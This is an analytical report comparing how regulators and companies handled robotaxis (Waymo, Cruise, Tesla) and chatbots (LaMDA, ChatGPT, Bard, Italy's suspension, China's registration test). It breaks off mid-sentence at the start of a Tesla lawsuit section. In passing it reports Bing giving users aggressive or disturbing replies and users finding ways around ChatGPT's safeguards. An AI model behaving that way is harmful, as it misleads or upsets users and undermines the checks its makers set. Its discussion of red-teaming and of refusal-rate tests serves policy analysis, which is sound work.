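Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, after years of testing on California freeways. On 18 May 2026 some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides in Los Angeles, San Francisco, Phoenix and Miami, and resumed them in late July after changing its software.

The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Another tried to get past California Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo reported no injuries or collisions. A motorist filmed the car on Interstate 280, and the video spread on social media, according to Paoletto's *California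 bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any Californian freeway. It called the operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered places where people were working. They had kept doing so despite earlier restrictions and corrective measures, according to a DMV spokesman quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the order came after the video from Interstate 280 had gone viral, so public attention may have played a part.

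California could not restrict Waymo in other states, but the company suspended its freeway service in all five areas where it used freeways. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists these as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo can still test on Californian freeways with a trained specialist in the car.

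This was a much smaller stop than Cruise's. Waymo still provided more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The May pause lasted about two months, but the November restriction has no end date. To have it lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

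Waymo has also issued federal recalls, including four since the start of 2025 that concern how its cars respond to barriers, buses and roadworks. The first two counts below are from Waymo's filings with NHTSA, and the third is a rounded press figure.

| Recall | Cars | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Cars could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Cars could pass school buses that had stopped for children |
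| June 2026 | nearly 4,000 | Cars could drive into freeway construction zones |
| November 2026 | – | Cars drove into closed freeway lanes |

*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported the last of these on 21 November, five months after the June recall for much the same behaviour. The June remedy had evidently not been enough.

The school-bus recall had a similar history. In Austin, Texas, the school district's bus cameras recorded Waymo cars illegally passing buses while children could have been crossing. Waymo had updated its software by mid-November 2025, but the district reported further violations that month. NHTSA later opened a query into whether the fix was adequate.

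A software recall can reach every car within days, whereas a mechanical one may take months of garage visits. But a software fix is harder to verify. A mechanic can check whether a brake part has been replaced, while software that handles one arrangement of cones may still fail at another, and the company may not find out until a car encounters it on the road.

### Correction or gate

All three stops were corrections made after the cars were already on public roads. They also did little to delay competitors. Waymo received permission to test without a driver in California seven months after Uber's crash, and permission to charge for driverless rides in Los Angeles about four months after Cruise's suspension. If visible accidents had made regulators reject the technology as a whole, Waymo would probably have had trouble getting either permission.

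A correction can still become a condition that the company must meet before it resumes service. Waymo must now produce evidence before it may return to Californian freeways. No regulator required this in the other states where it paused voluntarily. Cruise faced the same kind of requirement for its entire driverless service in California and never met it. Visible incidents may also have delayed launches by making other companies more cautious, but none of these cases shows by how much.

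The incidents were also less visible than the usual argument assumes. The public learned only three weeks later that the Cruise car had dragged the woman. In Tempe, the published video was misleading, and investigators needed the company's data to establish what the software had done. In both crashes, the most important facts were inside the car or on the company's servers.

### Whether scrutiny matches the risk

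The response was not proportional to the number of injuries. According to Quinn Emanuel, the October 2023 crash was the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles. In Waymo's latest comparison, human drivers injured about one pedestrian per 2.9 million miles, which would mean one or two injuries over the distance Cruise drove. This estimate is rough because the two companies drove in different places, and a single injury is weak evidence. But there is no sign in these figures that Cruise's cars injured pedestrians more often than human drivers did.

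The DMV nevertheless had a reasonable case for stopping them. If one robotaxi drives off with a person underneath, every car running the same software may do so in the same circumstances, whereas one human driver's strange mistake doesn't make other drivers more likely to make it. A single incident can therefore reveal a fault in the whole fleet long before the injury rate does. The DMV also had to rely on Cruise's account to judge how serious the fault was, and that account had just proved incomplete.

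Uber's fleet had driven only a few million miles, while American drivers cover more than 90 million miles per death, so a death that early was a bad sign but not a reliable measure of the cars' safety. The NTSB found that the software discarded tracking data and suppressed braking, which was much stronger evidence that the cars were unsafe to test with one inattentive operator.

Waymo's case is harder to judge. Its cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but that comparison excludes freeways, where California restricted them. Nobody has published a rate at which human drivers enter closed construction zones, so it is unclear whether Waymo's cars do so more often. Three Waymo cars entered one in a single incident, after a recall meant to prevent this, and a car at freeway speed could kill a road worker. Restricting only freeway driving seems proportionate to that evidence.

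Tesla kept selling Autopilot throughout a federal investigation that linked its misuse to fatal crashes, while California restricted Waymo within days over incidents in which nobody was hurt. This is largely because Waymo needs a state permit to run cars without a driver, and the DMV can restrict that permit at once. A Tesla owner using Autopilot needs only a driving licence.

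## Google's withheld chatbot and the release of ChatGPT

Unlike a driverless taxi in California, a chatbot needed no permit in the United States, so only its maker could delay its launch. Google withheld a capable chatbot for years, citing safety and its reputation, while OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after its executives ordered a launch. Google changed course within months of that release, and the timing helps show why it had waited.

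### Two early withdrawals

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in March 2016 over its racist posts, and Peter Lee of Microsoft Research apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He promised to bring Tay back only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious users, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*.

Meta trained its language model Galactica on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and advertised it as a tool for summarising research and solving mathematical problems. Users found that it also produced plausible but false scientific text, and Meta removed the public demo after three days, on 17 November 2022, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023). The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* reports that the code stayed available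 and that Meta's chief AI scientist complained about the public reaction.

Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica after public criticism, without an order from any regulator. Tay's failure made some Google employees nervous about the chatbot their colleagues were building. Some OpenAI employees had reason to expect that ChatGPT would flop because Galactica had failed, but OpenAI launched it 13 days after Meta withdrew Galactica.

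### What Google built and who could use it

Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, which Google owns, started a chatbot called Meena as a side project in about 2018. Google described it in a research paper in 2020. The team wanted to release Meena, at least in a limited form, but Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. This account comes from Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*.

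Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the type of network behind modern language models, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA. The paper *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas et al., 2022) described a model with up to 137 billion adjustable weights, about 50 times as many as Meena. The model first drafted several replies. A filter removed those likely to be unsafe, and the system could then check factual statements with a search tool before it chose an answer.

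Making LaMDA larger improved its conversation but did little for its safety. Further training on examples that people had labelled helped more, though LaMDA remained well below human level on safety and factual support. Known sources supported 73.2% of its replies that made factual claims. The researchers also warned that their testers mostly found common problems and missed rare ones. They called LaMDA a recipe for eventually making "production-ready versions", which suggests that they did not consider it a finished product.

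Google let few people use LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented two prerecorded conversations in which LaMDA played Pluto and a paper aeroplane. The team behind Google Assistant, a voice helper with more than 500 million monthly users, experimented with LaMDA's answers but did not offer them to the public. From August 2022 small groups of Americans could try LaMDA in an app called AI Test Kitchen, which limited them to narrow exercises such as a conversation about dogs.

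De Freitas and Shazeer had left by then. Pichai had personally asked them to stay, without promising a release, but in November 2021 they founded a chatbot company, Character. Google dismissed another engineer, Blake Lemoine, after he claimed that LaMDA was sentient. He says the company also considered releasing a version in May 2022, but dropped the idea when his claims began to cause controversy inside Google.

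Executives gave reputation as a reason alongside safety. In December 2022 Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers carried much more "reputational risk" for Google, so it was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*. Current and former employees told reporters that executives also worried about search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. Because its main product is a search engine, Google had more to lose from invented facts than a start-up without one.

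These motives are hard to separate, since a dangerous answer would hurt both the user and the brand. LaMDA's test results show that Google had good reason to worry about safety, but its later behaviour suggests that safety wasn't its only reason for withholding the chatbot.

### OpenAI's two weeks

In mid-November 2022, OpenAI's executives told staff to release a chatbot in two weeks. The company had been preparing its next model, GPT-4, for early 2023 and planned to release chatbots with it. Some executives feared that a rival would upstage them first, according to a New York Times column by Kevin Roose that Picciano (2023) reproduces in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* They also thought releasing one built on an older model would bring in feedback they could use to improve GPT-4.

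A Reuters investigation published by Inside Retail in June 2026 identifies the rival as Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI employees. Four people told Reuters that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ordered the launch because of rumours of an Anthropic chatbot. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, but they agree on the deadline and the fear of a competitor.

OpenAI rushed the launch more than the technology. It had finished training the underlying model, from the GPT-3.5 series, in early 2022, and software developers had been using closely related models for almost a year. Beta testers had tried earlier versions of the chatbot for a few months.

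OpenAI (2022) described ChatGPT's training in its launch announcement. People first wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. They then ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which replies people would prefer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT to produce replies that the reward model scored highly. This process also taught ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests. A separate filter blocked some unsafe content, though OpenAI expected it to make mistakes.

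Before the launch, staff and outside groups tried to provoke bad answers (red-teaming). OpenAI's John Schulman said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023) that the biggest worry was the model's tendency to invent facts. But similar models were already available, so the team thought ChatGPT would be ready if it was better than those models. The team's "limited evaluations" indicated that it was a bit more factual and a bit safer. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, said that GPT-3.5 also produced all the bad outputs they had found.

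OpenAI therefore judged ChatGPT against other language models, whereas Waymo compares its cars with human drivers. Each new chatbot gives the next company a more permissive comparison, but a rival's self-driving car does not lower Waymo's benchmark, because it does not make human drivers worse.

OpenAI called the launch a "research preview" and listed the chatbot's faults in the announcement, including that it sometimes wrote plausible but incorrect answers. The label lowered expectations outside the company, and employees already expected little. They bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2023) quotes. ChatGPT had a million users within five days. Many employees, some of them in safety roles, did not realise it had launched.

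OpenAI's own podcast describes "a real decision the night before" about whether to launch ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2025). The company could make that decision alone and launch on the day it chose, because it didn't need regulatory approval.

### How Google and Microsoft responded

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2022 | Google's leaders declare a "code red" |
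| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard, a chatbot based on LaMDA, and starts outside testing |
| 7 February 2023 | Microsoft presents a chatbot in its Bing search engine, using OpenAI's technology |
| Later in February 2023 | Microsoft limits the length of Bing chats |
| March 2023 | Google opens Bard to the public |

Google changed its standards as well as its schedule. It scored products' readiness in several categories, and in December Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told her team that some compromises might be necessary. Child safety would still require a score of 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, which normally needed 99%. *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation in Insurance Journal, reported these details based on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers.

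One employee who tested Bard reported that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would have led to a crash, and another that its scuba-diving answers could get people killed. In February, nearly 7,000 employees viewed an internal message that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, members of Gennai's team concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm, and Gennai overruled them. She said she had added further risks to the analysis and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited "experimental" launch with more safeguards.

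Google's internal review therefore seems to have held back its chatbot. After the company relaxed its requirements, reviewers' objections no longer stopped the release, and Bard opened to the public about three months later. If Lemoine is right about May 2022, Google's caution delayed a public chatbot by at least ten months. The delay could be as long as three years if it started with Meena, but Meena was much weaker and might have attracted few users.

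Microsoft had an embarrassing start, with Bing giving some users false answers and others aggressive or disturbing ones. Microsoft called the product a work in progress, shortened the chats to make such replies less likely and kept it online. The commercial damage seems to have been small, since by April 2023 Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Bing on its devices. Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day in 2016, but by 2023 it expected Bing to win customers from Google.

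Google's fear for its reputation was well founded. Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value on 8 February 2023, after a factual error appeared in an advertisement for Bard. Google still opened Bard to the public the next month, presumably because its leaders thought waiting would harm the company more than releasing the chatbot.

### What an early release was worth

Altman said the average conversation cost OpenAI "single-digit cents" in computing. Two months after launch, ChatGPT was getting about five million visits a day. If each visit was one conversation that cost five cents, OpenAI would have spent about $250,000 a day. At that price, the $20 monthly subscription it introduced in February 2023 would pay for 400 conversations. A robotaxi company, by contrast, needs another car for every few dozen daily rides.

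ChatGPT often ran out of processing power, which limited its growth. In an interview quoted by Willison, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, recalled launching the subscription in something like a panic because "we were taking the product down all the time". But OpenAI could rent more computers to serve every country at once, without mapping each city first.

OpenAI could also correct mistakes easily. It updated ChatGPT several times in the chatbot's first three months, and when users found a way around the safeguards, engineers added the example to their training and testing data. Waymo can also update its whole fleet within days. The two products differ more in the harm a typical error can do before it is corrected than in how quickly it can be corrected.

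In one trial, testers rated 57% of replies from LaMDA, the chatbot Google withheld, as helpful when it recommended music. An unreliable answer saves time if checking it is quick enough, so a listener would benefit whenever trying a suggestion took less than 57% of the time needed to find a song alone. A few seconds of listening would usually be enough to judge a suggestion.

ChatGPT had more than 30 million users after two months, whereas Instagram took almost a year to reach 10 million. A better-known estimate put ChatGPT at 100 million, but Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considers it less reliable because it came from a company that infers traffic partly from browser extensions.

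OpenAI also reached a $10 billion deal with Microsoft within about two months of releasing ChatGPT, and in June 2026 it was seeking a stock-market valuation of around $1 trillion. Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* notes that the technical lead had changed hands many times by late 2025, and Reuters reports that Anthropic caught up after about three years. Being first seems to have given OpenAI a more lasting advantage in consumer users than in technology.

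OpenAI could not have based the decision on these numbers, since the most optimistic bet there was 100,000 users. Its executives were reacting to the risk of coming second. After ChatGPT succeeded, other companies could see how much they stood to lose by waiting.

### Whether competition was the cause

OpenAI and Google each made their decision just after news about a rival, and technical progress does not explain the timing well. Schulman said that ChatGPT's abilities, as measured by standard tests, differed little from those of the models OpenAI already offered. Conversational training made it easier to use, but much of that work was complete before November. Google's technology did not suddenly become safe in December either.

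Differences in reputation explain part of the contrast between Google and OpenAI, but they do not explain Microsoft's behavior. Microsoft was as established as Google and had already suffered from Tay, yet it released its chatbot before Google did. It had a small share of the search market, so it could gain a lot from disrupting search and lose little.

Anthropic, a start-up with no search business to protect, trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. This is good evidence that safety concerns alone can delay a chatbot. It also shows how competition ends such a delay, since Anthropic's reason for waiting weakened as soon as others released similar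 models. By then, rumours about the unreleased Claude had helped to trigger ChatGPT's launch.

Competition did not have the same effect on cars. Despite having rivals, Tesla continued to require a responsible driver in the cars it sold to the public, and Ford and General Motors gave up on robotaxis.

A rival's launch can lead a company to accept more risk, but the company still needs a product worth buying. Competition therefore probably determined when chatbots came out, but only because chatbots, unlike robotaxis, were already good enough to release despite their flaws.

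### Testing under competition since 2024

Some companies have since tested new models for less time. OpenAI spent less than a week on safety testing for its GPT-4o model in 2024 and sent invitations to the launch party before the tests began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*. A spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied cutting corners.

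In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers days for evaluations that had once taken weeks or months. EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* contrasts more than six months of testing for GPT-4 with less than a week for o3, a 2025 model. The shorter times suggest less thorough testing, but experience and automation can also make tests faster, and time alone does not show how thorough they were.

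Anthropic loosened its core safety commitments in February 2026, citing competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation, according to TBPN Digest's *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments citing competitive pressure* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, accused the company of dropping a "veneer of safety". She argued that its policies had never adequately addressed ordinary harms from existing chatbots (AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

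Yet less than two months later, on 7 April, Anthropic withheld its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how the company considered the model's hacking abilities too dangerous for general release and gave selected technology companies access first so that they could strengthen their defences. Despite competition, Anthropic was still willing to wait when it saw a specific and serious danger. The restricted release also hurt the company less than complete secrecy would have, because it could still show partners and investors what it had built.

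On 26 June 2026 OpenAI confirmed that, at the Trump administration's urging, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited group that the government had vetted. It said this process should not become the long-term default, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned that such limits could slow American developers and help their Chinese rivals. By 9 July reporters were asking how officials had decided that the model was safe enough for the public, and CSET's *How did the government decide OpenAI’s frontier model was safe to release?* (2026) notes that the government lacks transparency about how it evaluates such models.

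## Approval rules for chatbots: Italy's suspension and China's registration

American law let companies decide when to release chatbots, but Italy and China have both used the law to restrict chatbots. Italy forced ChatGPT offline in spring 2023, four months after its launch. China has required public chatbots to register since August 2023. China also approves cars that drive themselves under limited conditions, so one country's treatment of the two products can be compared.

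### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer without processing what the user typed, so the order in effect suspended ChatGPT in Italy. OpenAI blocked access from Italy and said it was willing to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

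The EU had no AI law at the time, and the Garante relied on its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* (2023) and WilmerHale's *Italy’s Privacy Regulator Takes Action Against ChatGPT* (2023) describe the alleged violations, which included the following:

- OpenAI did not tell people how it used their data.
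- It had no apparent legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models.
- It had no system to keep children out, although its own terms set a minimum age of 13.

The Garante also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

The Garante (2023) used its power under the GDPR to limit or ban the processing of personal data. It did not have to show that ChatGPT was dangerous, and it did not test the chatbot's answers for safety or rely on product safety law. It would have had much weaker grounds to act against a chatbot that handled data properly but gave dangerous medical advice.

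OpenAI's executives met the authority on 5 April, and over the next two days the company offered to cooperate and asked the authority to revoke the order (Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023 [9874702]* (2023)). The authority agreed to lift the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by 30 April (Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023)). ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after OpenAI blocked it.

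OpenAI got ChatGPT back online in Italy by making changes that did not require a different model. It explained which personal data it used for training and gave Europeans a form to object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT. It also offered to delete false statements about people, saying it could not yet correct them. Italian users had to confirm that they were adults, or at least 13 with a parent's consent, and new users had to enter their date of birth.

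The investigation continued, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and had not properly informed users, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. OpenAI also had to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media (Lewis Silkin, 2025). The company said the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue during the relevant period.

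The Court of Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026 (Cross-Border Data Forum, *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*, 2026). The court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine the alleged violations (ADVANT Nctm, *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order*, 2026). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European establishment normally leads cross-border cases. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the 2023 suspension, but it had one in Ireland before the Garante fined it (PPC Land, 2026). Only Italy's highest court could now reinstate the fine.

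Italy suspended ChatGPT after its launch and set conditions for its return, as California did when it restricted Waymo's freeway driving. The suspension shows that a government could quickly take a chatbot offline under an existing law. Italian users lost access for four weeks, while users in the rest of the EU kept it.

### How China registers a chatbot

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The procedure for a company with a new chatbot has five steps.

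1. The company checks whether the measures apply. They cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use a model without offering it to the public.
2. If the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, the company must carry out a security assessment. This criterion is broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots. The company examines its training data, the model's answers and its safeguards.
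3. It files a description of its algorithm with the central CAC. This duty comes from rules on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022, before ChatGPT existed.
4. It separately applies to its provincial cyberspace office to register the service, as Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, explain. National authorities then review the application.
5. Once the service is online, the company must display the model's name and registration number.

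A company that builds an app on someone else's registered model needs to register only with the local office, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告* (2026).

The fourth step, which China officially calls a "filing", works more like an approval. Mercedes-Benz could simply offer ChatGPT to its American drivers, but its Chinese voice assistant needed a recommendation from Beijing's authorities and then had to pass a review by several national ones. It had passed by November 2025, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

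### What the test measures

Since 1 November 2025 the technical basis for the assessment has been a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) provides an English translation. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but its introduction states that it supports registration. The standard lists 31 risks and sets these minimum requirements:

| Test | Question bank | Sample | Pass mark |
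|---|---|---|---|
| Are the answers free of all 31 risks? | 2,000 questions | 1,000 checked by people and 1,000 by software | At least 90% |
| Does the model refuse questions it should refuse? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions it should answer? | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the standard, while the other numbers come from an appendix of reference methods. The company must update its question banks at least once a month.

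The limit on refusals stops a chatbot from passing by declining to discuss anything sensitive. The questions it is expected to answer must cover topics such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

A 90% pass rate allows 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 to contain prohibited content. Users should see a smaller share of such answers, because the test questions are meant to provoke them and the pass rate applies to the model's raw output. The company must also screen what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter prohibited content.

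The test concentrates on politics and discrimination. It must include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks in these two groups, such as inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and discriminating by gender or ethnicity. Each of the other 14 risks, such as infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets, violating privacy and endangering somebody's health, needs at least 20. The standard lists factual errors as a risk only for services with higher safety requirements, such as medical or financial information. Providers of other chatbots must take measures to reduce errors, but the standard sets no maximum error rate.

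None of the 31 risks specifically covers helping users build biological or chemical weapons, helping them hack, or a model escaping human control. A tester could count bomb-making instructions as promoting terrorism or endangering health, but the standard does not require testers to ask about them. A model could therefore pass without being tested for its most dangerous abilities.

CSET also doubts that China can enforce the stricter requirements, given the fierce competition and rapid release of new models in its AI industry.

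### How long chatbots waited

Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot on 16 March 2023 and let invited users try it. It opened Ernie Bot to the public five and a half months later, on 31 August, 16 days after the measures took effect. Approval was probably not the only reason for the wait, since Baidu was also still improving the model. Google opened Bard to the public about six weeks after announcing it. If Baidu would have needed about as long without the rules, approval delayed Ernie Bot's public release by around four months.

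In February 2026, Beijing city officials said they had cut the average registration time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

Upgrading a registered service can be faster still. After an important update, the standard requires the company to repeat its safety assessment in-house, but it does not mention a new government review. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, announced its R1 model on 20 January 2025 and put it in its public app the same day, with no visible gap between completion and release. China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's service was on the national register by the end of March.

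Apple waited much longer. It released Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices, in the United States in October 2024. China approved it in July 2026, and Apple was reportedly going to work with Baidu and Alibaba to offer it there (Tate, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, 2026). The first release there, on iPhones, was planned for December 2026 (EconoTimes, *Apple Intelligence Gains China Registration for Tablets and Laptops*, 2026).

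Approval came 21 months after the American release, with the Chinese release planned for five months after that. Apple needed some of that time to find local partners and adapt the product, so 21 months is an upper limit on the delay from the review itself. The iPhone approval did not cause the last five months of delay, because Apple already had it.

These examples suggest that registration delays Chinese companies by a few months at most, and foreign ones possibly by much more. ChatGPT is not available in China, although OpenAI also excludes the country from its service.

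### Level 3 cars in the same country

On 17 November 2023, three months after the chatbot rules took effect, four Chinese ministries launched a pilot scheme for Level 3 cars, which require a human to take over on request, and Level 4 cars (Hogan Lovells). A carmaker had to apply jointly with an organisation that would operate the cars. The ministries had to approve the model before it could join the road pilot, and a safety operator had to sit in the driver's seat (段, 王 and colleagues, 2023, *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读*).

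Nine carmakers, including BYD, Nio and Changan, received permission for public trials in June 2024 (S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China grants approvals to nine automakers for public trials*). The first two models won approval on 15 December 2025, almost 25 months after the scheme began. Ma (2025), in *China grants first-ever L3 autonomous driving approvals*, lists the conditions:

- Changan's electric saloon may drive itself in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h, in a single lane, on specified expressways in Chongqing.
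- The electric saloon from BAIC's Arcfox brand may drive itself at up to 80 km/h, also in a single lane, on specified expressways in Beijing.

According to cnyes, only one designated company in each city may operate the cars in the pilot. Beijing issued its first Level 3 licence plates to three cars on 23 December (Beijing Municipal Government, *Beijing Issues First Batch of L3 Dedicated License Plates*, 2025).

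The table compares the number of approved car models with the number of generative AI services on the national register. The register figures come from Cui (2025), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and the CAC.

| Date | Registered AI services | Approved Level 3 models |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | 0 |
| December 2024 | 302 | 0 |
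| July 2025 | over 490 | 0 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 2 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 2 |

In September and October 2026, 133 AI services completed registration in China, more than two a day. Another 955 apps had registered locally by the end of October. A second group of Level 3 cars was still going through the approval pilot on 22 October, according to TMTPost's *工信部装备工业一司郭守刚：L3级自动驾驶产品第二批准入试点工作正在进行* (2026). In December BYD obtained a permit for Level 3 driving at up to 120 km/h, but only for tests (TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026)).

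The approval process probably caused much of the delay for these cars. Mercedes was already selling Drive Pilot in Germany before the Chinese scheme began, so the basic technology existed. Nine Chinese carmakers wanted to offer such systems, but only two had an approved model by late 2026. But some of the others may not have been ready, and they also had reason to be cautious about liability. When the system is driving within its approved conditions, the carmaker becomes responsible for an accident (Luo, 2025, *China Grants Road Access to First Batch of L3 Automated Driving Vehicles*).

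China approved some kinds of automated car sooner than others. Wuhan and Chongqing let Baidu charge for rides in cars with nobody at the wheel in August 2022, a year before Ernie Bot opened to the public. Those permits covered small zones and a fleet that Baidu controlled, whereas approval for a production model is a step towards selling it to anyone.

### Whether the two approvals are comparable

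China's experience shows that generative AI can spread quickly even when services need approval. More than 700 million people in China use it, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). The register also shows that a government can decide who must apply, set a common test and process hundreds of applications a year. This is evidence against the claim that any approval requirement would have kept chatbots from the public for a decade, as some people believe such requirements did with cars.

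But China can register chatbots quickly partly because it tests so little. At two minutes an answer, one person could check 1,000 answers in about 33 hours. BAIC's car had completed the equivalent of more than 800,000 km of testing, according to *我国首批 L3 级自动驾驶车型准入许可公布* (轮胎上的印迹, 2026). Driving 800,000 km at the car's approved top speed would take 10,000 hours, although simulation may have replaced some of the driving.

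The vehicle assessment was also broader. 唐 and 周 (2025) report that officials examined the carmakers' capabilities and safety processes as well as the test results, and then allowed the systems only on typical, low-risk stretches of road. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that a mandatory standard will require simulation, track and road tests for Level 3 and Level 4 cars from July 2027. The chatbot standard requires protective measures for sensitive uses such as medical information, but once a general-purpose chatbot is registered, people across the country can immediately use it for almost any subject.

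Even the vehicle assessment fell short of statistical proof. Under Kalra and Paddock's method, a fleet would have to drive about eight times BAIC's distance without an injury to show that it is no worse than American drivers. The ministries made up for some of this uncertainty by limiting the speed, the roads and the number of cars.

The objection that the chatbot test is too narrow is therefore strong. China's register is good evidence that a content check can be quick, but it can't show how long a test for dangerous abilities would take. Such a test might still be much faster than vehicle approval, because testers can question many copies of a model at once and do not have to wait for rare events on a road. Deciding what result is good enough may be harder. China could set a 90% pass rate for avoiding offensive or politically unacceptable answers because a single failure rarely does much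 damage, but that rate would make little sense for a test of whether a model gives instructions to build a biological weapon.

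## Lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot and over chatbots

Italy and China acted against chatbots without having to show that anyone had been hurt. A lawsuit usually follows an injury, so it can delay a launch only if a company holds the product back because it expects to lose in court. American courts have now handled enough claims over Autopilot and chatbots to show which kind is easier to win and how much reason the companies had to worry.

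### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's 45 mph limit for such roads and took the car to 62 mph. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two pedestrians. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured.

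The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Benavides's family sued Tesla in April 2021, and Angulo sued the next year. One of their expert witnesses was Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser who had compared self-driving cars with chatbots. The plaintiffs alleged three main design defects:

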